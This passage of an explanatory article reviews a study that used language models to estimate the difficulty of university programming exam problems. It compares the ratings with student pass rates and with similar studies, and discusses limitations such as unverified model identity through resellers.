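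The result also depends heavily on one model. The ten models made 80 attempts across the eight problems, counting repairs as part of the attempt, and 11 of those attempts failed. Nine of the failures were on H, and the other two were on F and G. The paper describes the response patterns for F and G as identical, so the same model apparently failed both. Without that model, A to G would all tie and ρ could not exceed 0.58.

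The method would become less useful as models improve, because if every model solved every problem, there would be no order of difficulty to compare. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows this already happening in other subjects. Of the third of medical licensing questions that people found hardest, 70% were each solved by more than 90% of the models. Difficulty calculated from the models' right and wrong answers had a correlation with human difficulty of only 0.13 on the medical questions and at most 0.39 on the other three tests.

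### Rating a problem without solving it

In the second part, one model read each problem and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. This takes less computation than having ten models write and repair programs, and it still works when a model could solve every problem. The model received the question with its sample data and limits, a reference solution, and a description of the course and its students. It gave separate ratings for the ideas needed, the coding, the debugging, the risk of choosing too slow a method, and the reading, and an overall rating.

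Yan and colleagues chose ChatGPT for this role because it was the only model to solve all eight problems in the first part. They acknowledge that solving a problem and judging how hard students will find it are different skills.

The ratings covered 79 problems from the final exams of 11 parallel classes. The overall rating correlated with the students' pass rates at −0.871:

| Rating | Problems | Average pass rate | Students who never tried |
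|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 88.3% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 26 | 59.6% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 25 | 20.5% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 10 | 6.5% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5% | 85.8% |

Eight of the 79 problems are the ones from the first part, so the two results overlap a little. Each step up in the rating went with a fall of about 25 points in the pass rate. Teachers tend to put hard problems last, when students are running out of time, which could explain some of this fall. But it was still about 23 points after the researchers allowed for the exam and the problem's position in it.

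The correlation was weaker for whole exams, at −0.594 across the 11 classes. An average rating doesn't show how difficulty is spread across an exam's problems. The exam with the highest average, 3.4, had four hard problems and four that most students could attempt, and its students solved 48% of the problems on average. Another exam averaged 3.1 but had fewer easy problems, and its students solved 19%. A third had an ordinary average of 2.6 but 13 problems, and half of its students solved two or fewer.

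### Why the ratings worked less well in the introductory course

Yan and colleagues then had the same model rate 106 problems from 16 final exams that one teacher set for an introductory computing course between 2008 and 2025. The correlation with pass rates weakened to −0.552 for single problems and to −0.063, practically zero, for whole exams.

The main reason they give is that the classes differed more than the exams did. From 2020 to 2022, international students sat a separate exam that reused many of the questions for domestic students. In 2022 both exams had an average rating of 2.83, but domestic students passed 64.7% of the problems on average and international students 30.2%. The gaps were about as large in 2020 and 2021. A rating based on the question can't reflect such a gap, because the question is the same for both groups.

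The international exams are only part of the explanation. Without them, the correlation for the other 13 exams is still only about −0.20. The average pass rate also rose from 38% in the five exams between 2008 and 2017 to 60% in the eight later ones, while the average rating hardly changed. Students may have arrived better prepared, or the course may have trained them better for this kind of exam. Either change would distort a comparison across 17 years. It would also weaken the correlation for single problems, since problems with the same rating would have a higher pass rate in 2021 than in 2013.

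The exams were also too similar for an average rating to tell them apart. Fifteen of the 16 had average ratings between 2.3 and 2.9. Most had six problems, so changing one problem's rating by one level moves the average by 0.17.

Thirteen questions appeared twice in the collection with identical text and reference solutions, and the model gave five of them two ratings one level apart, even at temperature zero. Using averages for the repeated questions, or counting each only once, barely changed the correlation for single problems.

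### Questions from the practice bank

Twelve of the 79 problems came directly from a question bank that students use for practice. Students may find such a problem easy in the exam even if it is hard for someone who has never seen it. The model's ratings did not account for this practice, so Yan and colleagues cut the ratings of these 12 problems by a quarter to estimate their difficulty in the exam. They call the quarter a cautious assumption rather than a measurement, and also tried cuts of 10% and 40%.

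The cuts made the agreement with the students slightly worse. The correlation was −0.871 without a cut, −0.857 with a 25% cut and −0.780 with a 40% cut. On average, 36.6% of students solved the 12 problems, compared with 42.8% for the other 67, although the model had given the two groups nearly the same ratings.

This doesn't show that practice is useless, because eight of the 12 problems made up one class's entire exam, and that class may have been weaker. The label also records only that a question was in the bank, not how many students had worked on it. A better test would give some classes practised questions and other classes new ones, or at least use individual students' practice records.

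Yan and colleagues argue that a gap between the model's difficulty rating and the students' results can be informative. If the model rates a problem as hard but most students solve it, the students may have seen it before. If the model rates a problem as moderate but almost nobody solves it, the exam may have been too long, or the course may not have covered the topic. The exam with 13 problems seems to be an example of the second case.

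A gap on a single problem is weak evidence, though. One level corresponds to about 25 points in the pass rate, and the model sometimes changed its rating by a level when it was given the same question again. A gap across a whole exam is more convincing, but it might come from a strong or weak class. Teachers would have to check other information, such as the practice records, to find out.

### The same order for different reasons

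Models and students may find the same problems hard but fail them for different reasons. Problem H is the clearest case. Nine models submitted programs that didn't work, while 97.5% of the 120 students submitted nothing. Most students had given up on the problem or run out of time.

The same applies to the harder problems, since most students never tried those rated 4 or 5. Where students did submit, the ratings were only weakly related to how they failed. The model's rating for the risk of choosing too slow a method had a correlation of 0.350 with the share of submissions that exceeded the time limit, the strongest of any of its ratings for that kind of failure.

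The agreement may also be limited to this type of exam. All the problems asked for programs, which models do best, whereas in Bucharest the models and students diverged widely on algorithms worked out by hand. The Peking problems are also public, so models may have been trained on some of them, which would make those problems easier for the models than their difficulty suggests.

Other tests have found much weaker agreement. Li and colleagues had more than 20 models rate questions from four exams in medicine, English and mathematics, and the average correlation with human difficulty was 0.28. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) combined ratings and answers from several models on two American medical licensing exams, and the best combination reached correlations of 0.447 and 0.494 (*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*). An and Wang (2026) studied university data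 science courses, which are closer to the Peking courses, and found a correlation of 0.06 between models' difficulty labels and students' answers to 311 questions (*Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*).

The spread of difficulty is one likely reason for the difference. A correlation is easier to find when some problems are trivial and others nearly impossible, as in the Peking exams. In the data science courses, all the students who answered got about 70% of the questions right, so there was little variation for the labels to predict.

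The information the model receives probably matters too. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) removed numbers such as the maximum input size from 1,825 LeetCode problems and asked GPT-4o to label each problem easy, medium or hard. Its labels matched the site's on only 37.75% of the problems, and it called 83% of the hard ones easy. The size limit often decides how hard a programming problem is. Comparing every pair of numbers is fine for a list of 100, but a list of 100,000 takes about five billion comparisons, so the student has to find a better method. The Peking model was given these limits and a reference solution, but it was also much newer than GPT-4o, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the difference in results.

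### A rating model without proof of identity

Yan and colleagues used a model to rate the problems through a third-party service, which returned the label gpt-5.6-sol, the name of an OpenAI model. They state that the label can't prove which model produced the ratings, and they avoid calling them official ChatGPT ratings.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested three services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On one set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the three resellers. These results do not show that the service in the Peking study substituted another model.

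Uncertainty about which model produced the ratings doesn't affect the correlation, because the ratings put the problems in nearly the same order as the students did. But another university that uses OpenAI's model directly may get different ratings. The model was originally chosen because ChatGPT succeeded on the eight problems, and that reason may not apply to the model that answered.

Even when a model's identity is proven, its replacement needs fresh checks. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 judged the difficulty of reading and writing questions better than the newer GPT-5.4, which tended to underestimate it. The Peking study used one model and one set of ratings for each collection. A few older ratings from two other models agreed closely on 12 problems, but Yan and colleagues don't count this as a proper test because they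 lack the original responses and didn't choose the problems at random.

### What the ratings may be used for

Yan and colleagues want teachers to use the ratings to review questions before an exam, compare the structure of exams or look for problems that went wrong. They rule out using them to judge individual students or to adjust marks automatically. They say teachers should see warnings such as "high difficulty" instead of exact scores, and make the final decision themselves. The teacher who set the exam should be able to object, and students should be told when AI is used in their assessment.

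They also recommend keeping the model's name, the prompt, the date and the raw responses. While checking their own data, they found that the output of a simple rule-based script could easily be mistaken for a model's ratings if nobody had recorded where it came from. Before sending questions and solutions to an outside service, a department should confirm that the provider may not train on them.

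The study can't establish how large a difference in difficulty between two classes would be unfair. The 11 exams had no shared set of questions to link their scores, and the classes took no common test of ability beforehand. Pass rates for a whole class also hide differences within it, so an exam that is easy for experienced programmers and very hard for beginners can have the same pass rate as one that is moderately hard for everyone.
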